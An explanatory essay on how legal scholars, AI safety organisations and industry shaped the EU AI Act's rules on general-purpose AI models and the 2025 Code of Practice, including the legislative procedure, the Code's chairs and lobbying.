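# Legal Scholars, AI Safety Researchers and the European Rules on General-Purpose AI

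## Background: the law, the Code and the idea of an epistemic community

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. One chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT, which can write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document in which 13 independent experts set out how the companies that develop such models can comply with the Act.

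Many ideas in the law and the Code predate them. Some come from European scholars of technology law, others from researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI. Lawyers and safety researchers do not always mean the same thing by "risk" or "test", so an idea from one group can change when it enters a text that the other has to apply. Tracing an idea this way requires some knowledge of how the EU makes laws and what it expects them to leave open.

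### How an EU law is made

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can normally propose a new law. It sends its draft to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and to the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. The two bodies have equal legislative power and must agree on an identical text, as Del Monte explained in *Understanding trilogue* (2025).

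Each body first works out its own position. In the Council, a working party of national experts goes through the technical points, and the member states' ambassadors handle the more political ones. The governments often agree on a political position, called a "general approach", so that Parliament knows roughly what they want before it has finished its own work. Parliament prepares its amendments in committee and then votes on them.

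The two positions hardly ever match, so negotiators from both bodies meet the Commission in a trilogue, an informal meeting behind closed doors. The EU treaties allow up to three formal readings of a draft, but the trilogue usually makes most of them unnecessary. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85% of laws pass at the first reading or the start of the second. In Parliament's ninth term, from 2019 to 2024, all did, according to the European Parliament. Both bodies must still formally approve the text their negotiators agree on. Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

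This procedure makes some ideas easier to trace than others. The Commission's proposal, the Council's general approach and Parliament's amendments are separate, dated documents, so a phrase that first appears in one of them can be traced at least to an institution. If it first appears after the trilogue, it may have come from any of the three institutions or from someone with influence over a negotiator.

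The finished regulation applies directly in every member state. Its articles are legally binding. The recitals, which are numbered paragraphs before the articles, give the legislators' reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but the recitals impose no duties of their own.

### The product-safety approach

The Commission modelled the AI Act on EU law for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Those laws set general requirements, such as that a machine must have adequate guards, and leave the engineering to technical standards. The Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to write a standard. Once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows the standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers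 may ignore the standard, but they must then prove compliance some other way. For some products, an outside inspection body must also approve the design before sale.

The approach suits the EU's powers, because the AI Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for its single market. The Act therefore protects the public largely by setting conditions for selling products. Civil-society groups and some academics objected that this left too little room for fundamental rights, meaning the rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy and non-discrimination. During 2023 Parliament tried to give these rights more weight. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call the outcome a hybrid. In their reading, most provisions still concern product safety,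 standards and consumer protection, while others, such as the bans, deal with matters of discrimination and data-protection law.

The legislators based the requirements for AI systems on how the systems are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. Social scoring is an "unacceptable risk" and is illegal. Most of the law's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as CV-sorting software and credit scoring. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, and the rest to none. Gstrein and colleagues point out that a model with no particular purpose is hard to place on such a scale. The legislators eventually gave general-purpose models their own chapter.

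A law of this type depends on standards arriving on time, and the standards for high-risk systems were late. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties and gave this delay as one reason. For the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as recruitment, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

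### General-purpose models and the two tiers of duties

A model is the trained network, and a system is the product that someone builds around it. Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before market release. Recital 99, quoted in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives the example of large generative models, which produce text, audio, images or video.

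Engineers cannot measure "significant generality", so the Commission's guidelines add a rule of thumb. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. Some models that meet these criteria do not count, and some that miss them do. The guidelines bind only the Commission, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

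The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere in the world. Offering the model through a download, a cloud service or an app counts as placing it on the market. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

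Every provider has four duties under Article 53. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the wording in force since July 2026:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand it on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) or to national authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and to meet their own obligations;
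- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting statements by rightsholders that reserve their works from data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the first two duties but not the last two. All four duties concern information and copyright. Article 53 does not limit a model's capabilities, so the provider of a dangerous model could still comply with it in full.

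Article 55 covers only models with systemic risk, which is, in short, large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models itself. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will.

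These providers must meet the obligations in Article 53 and four more in Article 55, which is reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 55*). They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that stem from developing, releasing or using the model. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also secure the model and the hardware it runs on with an "adequate level" of cybersecurity. Open-source models are not exempt from these obligations.

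The law lists the extra duties in fewer than 150 words and leaves providers to work out which tests to run, which risks to look for, how much risk is too much and what "adequate" means. In a mature field of product law, existing standards would answer these questions. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models was ready when the duties began, and the meaning of "state of the art" depends on a young research field whose members still disagree about their methods.

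### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Providers that do not rely on a code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Code is the first such document for general-purpose models, though it carries less legal weight than a standard and gives no presumption of conformity.

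The AI Office organised the drafting. The 13 independent experts who wrote the text, its chairs and vice-chairs, took input from over 1,000 stakeholders, among them model providers, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil-society organisations, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The result has three separately authored chapters, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* matches to the two tiers:

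- Transparency, for all providers, with a standard form for documenting a model (Article 53);
- Copyright, also for all providers (Article 53);
- Safety and Security, for the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk (Article 55).

A company can sign one chapter without the others. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

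### Timeline

The whole process, from the first proposal to the first date on which the Commission could impose fines, took a little over five years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2022 | Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal in the trilogue |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
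| 14 November 2024 | First draft of the Code |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft of the Code |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft of the Code |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties, including through fines |

Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

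The amending Regulation of July 2026 entered into force on 27 July, six days before enforcement began, but did not change this part of the timetable. The law firm Steptoe's note *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that it neither suspends nor defers the general-purpose duties. Within the general-purpose chapter, Articles 51 to 56, the Regulation replaced only Article 56(6), leaving the two tiers of duties as they were written in 2024. The old Article 56(6), preserved on artificialintelligenceact.eu, let the Commission approve a code through a formal legal act and so give it "general validity" across the EU. Under the new version, the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment, but can no longer formally approve the code. Elsewhere in the law, the Regulation widened the AI Office's supervision of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose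 model.

### Epistemic communities

Political scientists have a name for groups of experts who shape policy in this way. The standard definition comes from Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An epistemic community, in Haas's sense, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need there. Its members may come from several disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists, but they share four things:

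1. values, which give them a reason to act at all;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain, and so about which policies would lead to which results;
3. tests of validity, meaning criteria of their own for deciding what counts as knowledge;
4. a common policy aim, a set of practices they direct at those problems in the belief that people will be better off for it.

One of the special issue's cases is the protection of the ozone layer. In this case, the belief that governments ought to protect the atmosphere is a value, and the claim that certain industrial gases destroy ozone is a causal belief. Agreement on which measurements would settle that claim is a test of validity, and a campaign to restrict the gases is a policy aim.

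According to Haas, governments listen to experts because they face uncertainty. Officials dealing with a technical problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate need someone to explain how it works. Experts give them, in Haas's words, "neither guesses nor 'raw' data" but an interpretation, which also reflects the experts' wider view of the world. If members of the epistemic community then gain positions inside the administration, their influence can outlast the original uncertainty. EU legislators were in a similar position in 2023, when, as Gstrein and colleagues write, the popularity of ChatGPT surprised them halfway through their work on the AI Act. Experts went beyond giving advice on the Code and drafted it themselves.

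Haas also set limits to the theory. In the special issue, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the economic order after the Second World War, and found that experts could agree only in areas away from the political fight. Haas concluded from this and earlier studies that experts influence the form of particular policy choices, but that how far states follow the experts still depends strongly on the distribution of power. If the same holds for the AI Act, the experts' influence should be clearer in definitions, thresholds and testing methods than in the decision to regulate general-purpose models at all.

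To show that a community had an effect, the papers in the special issue identified its members and their beliefs, traced what they did, and compared policymakers over time or across countries. Comparing countries is hard with a single EU law, so most of the evidence has to come from tracing what members did. A citation, a drafting role or a submission that legislators took up is evidence of influence. Shared wording is weaker evidence, because both texts may have drawn on a third.

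Legal scholars and safety researchers may form two epistemic communities, one, or something looser. They differ most plainly on Haas's third feature. A legal scholar tests a claim against statutes, judgments and principles, while a safety researcher tends to want an experiment. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at the AI Office, describe the same divide among the people who now have to implement the AI Act. An engineer asked to "assess robustness" will, they write, reach for a benchmark and a numerical threshold, while a lawyer reading the corresponding article will think of obligations and the state of the art, and neither can easily check the other's work.

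Here, "translation" means carrying a concept across that divide into a text that people from another field must interpret and apply. Buscemi and colleagues discuss high-risk systems, but Article 55 creates the same difficulty. A researcher can read "state of the art" as the latest practice at the best laboratories, while a lawyer has to find in it a duty that a company could be fined for breaching.

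## The people and organisations who supplied the expertise

Researchers who study whether AI systems treat people fairly and whether outsiders can inspect them also took part in the European debate on general-purpose AI, alongside legal scholars and AI safety researchers. In theory, Haas's four features distinguish the three groups fairly well.

| | Legal scholars | Safety researchers | Fairness and transparency researchers |
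|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Fundamental rights, proportionality, legal certainty | Preventing severe or irreversible harm | Equal treatment, public accountability |
| Causal beliefs | Harm comes from how people use a system and from gaps in responsibility for it | Danger grows with a model's capabilities | Harm starts in training data, design choices and the power of a few companies |
| Tests of validity | Statutes, judgments, consistency with other law | Experiments on models, forecasts, surveys of experts | Audits, measurements of bias, checks on what companies disclose |
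| Policy aim | Duties that authorities and courts can enforce | Duties on developers of the most capable models | Disclosure, and rules that cover general-purpose AI broadly |

### Three groups of experts

The legal scholars include Philipp Hacker in Germany, Lilian Edwards in Britain and Natali Helberger in the Netherlands. They reason from fundamental rights and from general principles of EU law, such as proportionality (a rule may burden people no more than its aim requires) and legal certainty (people can tell from the text what the law demands of them). Much of their work is checking provisions against related areas of law. In *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, for instance, Veale and Quintais (2026) read the new duties alongside copyright law and its recent cases. Scholars can share this method and still disagree about what the law should say, so a common policy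 aim is the feature that fits them least.

The best-known safety organisation in Brussels is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark founded in 2014. According to NEWS.am, summarising a report by Politico, it opened its Brussels office with a team of three in mid-2021, just as discussion of the Commission's proposal began. Its backers included Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. In FLI's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, the EU team said its two priorities were reducing the "(existential) risk" of increasingly powerful AI, chiefly the risk of human extinction, and regulating autonomous weapons. FLI also runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site for the text of the law.

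Three other organisations supplied expertise. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a British research institute that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI policy. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking organisation that studies global catastrophes, proposed a threshold based on computing power.

Safety organisations do not always argue from catastrophe. The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) urged governments and Parliament to pass the law, citing first fundamental rights and then legal certainty for businesses. A lawyer could have written most of it, whether The Future Society chose these terms out of conviction or to suit its audience. A document's vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to which group produced it.

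The fairness and transparency researchers include the AI Now Institute in New York and Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). In 2023 the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and others published a brief arguing that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and that the AI Act must not exempt it. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed. CRFM did more measuring. It compared the companies' practices with Parliament's draft rules and found that they rarely disclosed enough about their data, computing and deployment, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reported. (Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group that investigates lobbying.)

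FLI and AI Now agreed on the main policy choice, and both asked legislators to bring general-purpose AI into the law. FLI did so largely because the technology was becoming more powerful so quickly, while AI Now was concerned about harms it already saw. We therefore cannot tell from the law's coverage of these models which of the two, if either, persuaded legislators.

The groups also read one another's work and publish alongside one another. Hacker and colleagues presented their 2023 paper on regulating ChatGPT at the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion from the safety side, cites the AI Now brief.

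It is less clear that AI researchers as a whole form one epistemic community. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treated them as one because they had recognised expertise and access to decision-makers, though it also recorded doubts about their coherence on military AI. Most AI researchers never worked on EU law. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), a position paper, was still urging machine-learning researchers to engage more closely with EU policymakers a year after the law passed. The safety organisations in Brussels, a small and organised part of the field, come closest to Haas's definition.

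### People who work in both fields

Some lawyers have made careers at AI safety institutions. Jonas Schuett, a lawyer at GovAI, writes on how AI companies should manage risk. The Institute for Law & AI employs legal researchers to work on advanced AI, and in April 2026 it launched the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. In European legal practice, a commentary explains a law article by article. The institute's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) describes the Cambridge Commentary as the first devoted only to the EU's provisions on general-purpose AI.

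Its general editor, Christoph Winter, directs the institute and teaches at Cambridge. Contributors mark where the legislation is clear and where it is ambiguous, and give the strongest arguments for each reading. If they favour one, they have to say so. This applies a lawyer's test of validity to the safety researchers' subject, and could help a court or regulator interpret a term such as "state of the art". The work came too late to affect the wording of either text, because the AI Act had been in force for 20 months and the Code had been finished for nine.

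Lawyers and safety researchers also write together. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt asked how well the AI Act deals with AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Gardhouse and Oueslati work at The Future Society, while Kolt holds a post in both law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Oueslati had already written about the Code with Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director responsible for fundamental rights who now teaches law.

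Funding also links the fields. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge support from the Israel Science Foundation, a public funder, and from two philanthropic funders of AI safety work, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Such grants probably affect which legal questions attract full-time researchers, though they do not determine the conclusions.

### The 13 chairs

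The Code gave some of these experts a far more direct role. The details in the following table come from the short biographies of the chairs that the Commission published in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Working group | Name and role | Field and position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, co-chair (transparency) | Computer science; director, ELLIS Alicante |
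| | Alexander Peukert, co-chair (copyright) | Law; professor, Goethe University Frankfurt |
| | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair (transparency) | AI and society; Stanford CRFM |
| | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair (copyright) | Law; professor, University of Ottawa |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald, chair | AI in science and medicine; Medical University of Vienna |
| | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | AI governance; University of Oxford |
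| | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Systems design; independent, formerly UK AI Safety Institute |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Deep learning; professor, Université de Montréal |
| | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | AI policy; director, KIRA Center, Berlin |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | AI; doctoral candidate, University of Cambridge |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake, chair | Technology policy; Stanford, former MEP |
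| | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | AI governance; former deputy director of GovAI |
| | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Computer science; doctoral candidate, Stanford |

Both law professors worked on copyright. None of the nine biographies for groups 2, 3 and 4, whose chairs wrote the Safety and Security chapter, mentions a post in law. A chapter on copyright needs copyright lawyers, but the apparent lack of lawyers among the safety chairs is harder to explain, because they had to turn Article 55 into specific commitments, which is legal interpretation. Castets-Renard could have helped with that too, as her research also covers AI law, data protection and human rights.

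The risk groups had some knowledge of law-making and discrimination. Schaake spent ten years in the European Parliament, and Ziosi worked on algorithmic bias during her doctorate. Not all nine were engineers, then, but neither Schaake nor Ziosi is a substitute for a specialist in fundamental rights law.

As a result, each part of the Code went largely to the experts who already cared most about its subject. Bommasani, who worked on transparency, came from the Stanford centre that had studied what AI companies disclose. Zacherl and Rajkumar, who worked on risk, had both helped to build the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

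Several chairs already knew one another's work through the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs the report, which reviews research on the risks of advanced AI. Privitera was lead writer of the first edition, and Oliver sat on its advisory panel. A later update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), lists writers from the safety organisations KIRA, GovAI, SaferAI and Apollo Research. This is the sort of network that Haas had in mind. These ties do not prove that the members voted as a bloc or agreed on the Code, and the report endorses no particular policy.

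### How the AI Office chose them

The AI Office selected the chairs from independent experts who had applied by 25 August 2024. Its stated criteria were expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance. It announced the names on 30 September, the day of the opening plenary.

Legislators had been asking about the process for months, and in July a group of MEPs wrote to request that civil society, academics and companies take part in the drafting (ANSA, *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses*, 2024). The following month, Zenner and Kutterer's *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (2024) called the future chairs "de facto pen holders" and asked the AI Office to choose them on merit. Kai Zenner had worked on the AI Act negotiations as head of office for the German MEP Axel Voss, and Cornelia Kutterer advised SaferAI. They pointed out that many leading safety experts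 worked outside the EU, which would make it hard to meet the usual expectations about nationality.

About a week before the announcement, Voss and two other MEPs, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, asked the Commission in writing how it was choosing the chairs and how the chairs could produce an adequate Code in so little time (Kroet, *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*). Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* adds that the MEPs had doubts about the chairs' international expertise. The Commission had not replied when it announced the names. Bertuzzi heard that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments (*EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*, 2024).

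All three MEPs had negotiated the AI Act for their political groups, so they knew how much the law left for the Code to settle. They asked about the procedure before the names were public, so their question is not evidence that MEPs objected to safety researchers as such.

Ten of the 13 chairs were EU nationals, but at least seven worked at universities in North America or Britain, three of them at Stanford. Getting people with experience of the most advanced models seems to have required appointing some who worked outside the EU. Zenner later thought this worthwhile, and in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) gives the vice-chairs much of the credit for the Code's adoption, citing their practical expertise and the "countless hours" they put in.

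Member states, however, insisted on national quotas for the scientific panel, a standing body of 60 experts that advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. Zenner complained about the quotas. The European Commission (2025) told applicants that at least four-fifths of the members should come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with one to three from each member state.

### Three grades of evidence

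Similar wording is the weakest evidence that an expert influenced a legal text. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argued that enthusiasm for AI safety had already shifted the AI Act away from protecting people against structural harm. As evidence, Deepak P. cited the 2021 draft, which used "safety" mainly for the safety of people, and a Parliament press release of December 2023, which spoke of ensuring that AI "is safe". But "safe" is an ordinary word that is common in product law, and the press release is not part of the Act.

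Shared wording is stronger evidence of influence when the phrase has a known origin. Researchers at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Parliament used the term in its 2023 amendments and, as Corporate Europe Observatory noted, largely followed the Stanford definition. Parliament very likely got the term from Stanford, though perhaps through intermediaries.

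Documented contact is better evidence. On 21 March 2022, Tegmark spoke by video link at a parliamentary hearing on the AI Act and asked that general-purpose systems meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an account of the speech. This shows that FLI made a specific request to legislators while they could still act on it, but it doesn't show whether legislators would have done the same without the speech.

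Testimony from negotiators can help with that, because they know which arguments came up in private. Zenner told Politico that FLI was pragmatic and had legal and technical expertise, even if it sometimes worried too much about technology. Zenner and Kutterer also say that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, proposed using a code of practice, an idea he borrowed from the EU's 2022 code on disinformation. If they are right, a politician proposed the instrument through which safety researchers gained most of their influence.

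Negotiators have their own interests, and Zenner has long argued for bringing more technical experts into EU policy. A strong case for an expert's influence requires evidence that the expert proposed something distinctive, that legislators then heard about it, and that the text changed afterwards, along with confirmation of the connection from someone who was there. Few ideas in the AI Act are documented that completely.

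The claim that experts shaped the rules also has to explain the outcome better than other accounts do. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, used official documents, company papers and lobbying records to explain why legislators softened their position between June and December 2023. Wang credits European start-ups such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which had better access to their own governments than the American companies did and seemed more credible to them. Experts barely feature in this account. Because Wang relied on documents and did not interview the negotiators, the thesis is better at showing that the outcome matched the start-ups' demands than at showing why governments accepted them.

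### Funding and critics of the safety field

Critics think the safety field owes its position to money and a particular philosophy. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise effective altruism and longtermism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, published by the rights organisation AlgorithmWatch. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

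Their argument starts from expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. If extinction would wipe out an enormous number of future lives, even a 1% chance of it outweighs almost any harm to people now. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities are personal judgements collected by polling experts, rather than observed frequencies. They add that a right such as dignity cannot be included in the calculation at all. The second objection reflects a real difference between the groups, because lawyers normally treat a right as a limit on what others may do to produce a better overall outcome. The first objection applies less well to the Code's drafters, who could also draw on tests of existing models.

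Loi and colleagues also write that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. That figure covers research, not lobbying in Brussels. Their clearest example of the movement placing someone near lawmakers is an Open Philanthropy fellow in a US senator's office.

Some evidence is closer to the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's concern with catastrophe is increasingly influential there. That would fit Haas's point about experts who join the administration. However, an official's link to a movement does not show how they will apply the law. People with experience of testing advanced models are also rare, and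 many of them have worked at organisations with such links.

Corporate Europe Observatory argues instead that talk of existential risk helped large technology companies gain access to politicians and distracted from present harms. FLI's record does not fit this well, since Politico reported that Google and Microsoft were on the losing side of FLI's arguments over the AI Act.

### Industry's access to lawmakers and chairs

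Companies had far more contact with legislators than any of the expert groups. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the meetings on AI that MEPs and senior Commission officials disclosed in 2023. MEPs disclosed 277 meetings, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations and about one in ten with civil society. The imbalance was greater at the Commission, where 84 of 97 meetings were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. If academics influenced the Commission that year, they must have done so mostly through their publications, junior officials or other people's meetings.

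The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, but its counts come from public registers. They don't measure whether a meeting changed anything. Some of the documents the group obtained are more informative. Meta sent member states a 134-page table in the format the trilogue negotiators used, with its own wording in the column for the agreed text. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft commented on a plan to apply stricter rules only to the most capable models. The press reported that plan four days later.

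The technology sector was spending €113 million a year on EU lobbying by 2023, up from €97 million in 2021. In 2025, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone spent more than €35 million, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. FLI's team of three in Brussels had nowhere near this much money. The companies' task was also easier because France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for these models, partly to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

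Industry also had special access to the Code's chairs, as insiders described in *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, and 15 US companies made up nearly half of the invited firms. Some 350 other organisations could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool, then vote on which ones the chairs should answer. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers said that only minor changes were still possible.

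Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage. The Commission's own description does not quite support this. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission explained that providers, as the "main addressees" of the Code, were invited to these workshops in addition to the plenary. There is a reasonable case for consulting the companies that will have to follow a document, but the workshops still gave them extra access. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

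Access mattered most in the final months. Google and Microsoft, in identical words, asked the chairs to move large-scale illegal discrimination to the list of optional risks, and the third draft did so. This suggests, but does not show, that the chairs acted because of the request. In March 2025, legislators who had negotiated the AI Act warned the Commission against weakening it under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration (Meyer 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). By June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati 2025) had accused the Commission of showing the latest text only to a few leading US companies.

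The AI Office had also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, to help run the process. Wavestone had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman. The contractors mainly organised meetings and communications, but insiders said that they also reviewed or summarised written comments, which gave them some say in how other people's arguments reached the chairs.

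The AI Act provided for an Advisory Forum to bring outside views to the Commission, and the forum was meant to give civil society a permanent channel. Applications closed in September 2025. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* shows that in April 2026, four months before enforcement was due to begin, organisations were still asking the AI Office when the forum would exist.

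## From regulating uses to regulating models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose", a term from product-safety law for the use that the provider intends and describes in its instructions and advertising. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* explains that this works for products with a single purpose, because their risks can be assessed in advance. Many older AI systems were like this, but a large language model has no particular purpose. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023), Boine, then a doctoral candidate in law, and Rolnick, a computer scientist, compared the problem to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

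Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to software firms. One customer builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the proposal's list of high-risk uses, so the customer must manage the tool's risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the tool works and test its accuracy and security. The model's developer has none of these duties because it did not intend the model for recruitment. But if the model ranks women lower because of patterns in its training text, only the developer can inspect that text or retrain the model, even though the customer is responsible for the tool.

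Safety researchers were among the first to comment on the proposal. The *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* is dated 4 August 2021, and a group that included researchers at Cambridge published its own response six days later (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues 2021, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*). Risto Uuk, who leads FLI's European policy work, writes that FLI and others warned during the consultation that the proposal had no way to deal with general-purpose AI (Uuk 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

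### The Council's drafts, 2021 and 2022

Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the country in the chair, called the presidency, drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic each dealt with general-purpose AI differently. Their three texts, Parliament's position and the final law would have treated the two companies in the hiring example as follows.

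| Text | Developer of the language model | Company that builds the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenian presidency, 29 November 2021 | No duties | All high-risk duties |
| French presidency, 13 May 2022 | Most high-risk duties, unless it rules out high-risk uses or is a small or medium-sized company | All high-risk duties, with information from the developer |
| Council position, 6 December 2022 | High-risk duties once the Commission has adapted them, unless it rules out high-risk uses | All high-risk duties, with information from the developer |
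| Parliament's position, 14 June 2023 | Special duties for all foundation models, whatever their use | All high-risk duties, with information from the developer |
| Deal of 8 December 2023 | Information and copyright duties, and further duties if the model carries systemic risk | All high-risk duties, with information from the developer |

Slovenia took the proposal's logic to its conclusion. The recital to its Article 52a, which appears in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), stated that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so a law about purposes could not apply to them. Anyone who built such a system into a high-risk product became the provider of that product, even without modifying the system.

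Edwards (2022), in *Expert opinion*, welcomed the last point because it closed a loophole for companies that used a model unchanged, but she objected to the rest. She argued that the AI Act treated providers like dishwasher manufacturers, although many companies may contribute to an AI system. In one of her examples, an academic publishes a training method, a start-up uses it to train a model, a cloud company sells software containing the model, and a government department buys the software for a public service. The system becomes high-risk only at the last step, and the department may have neither the data nor the technical staff to check it. Edwards wrote that Article 52a "exculpates the large tech suppliers".

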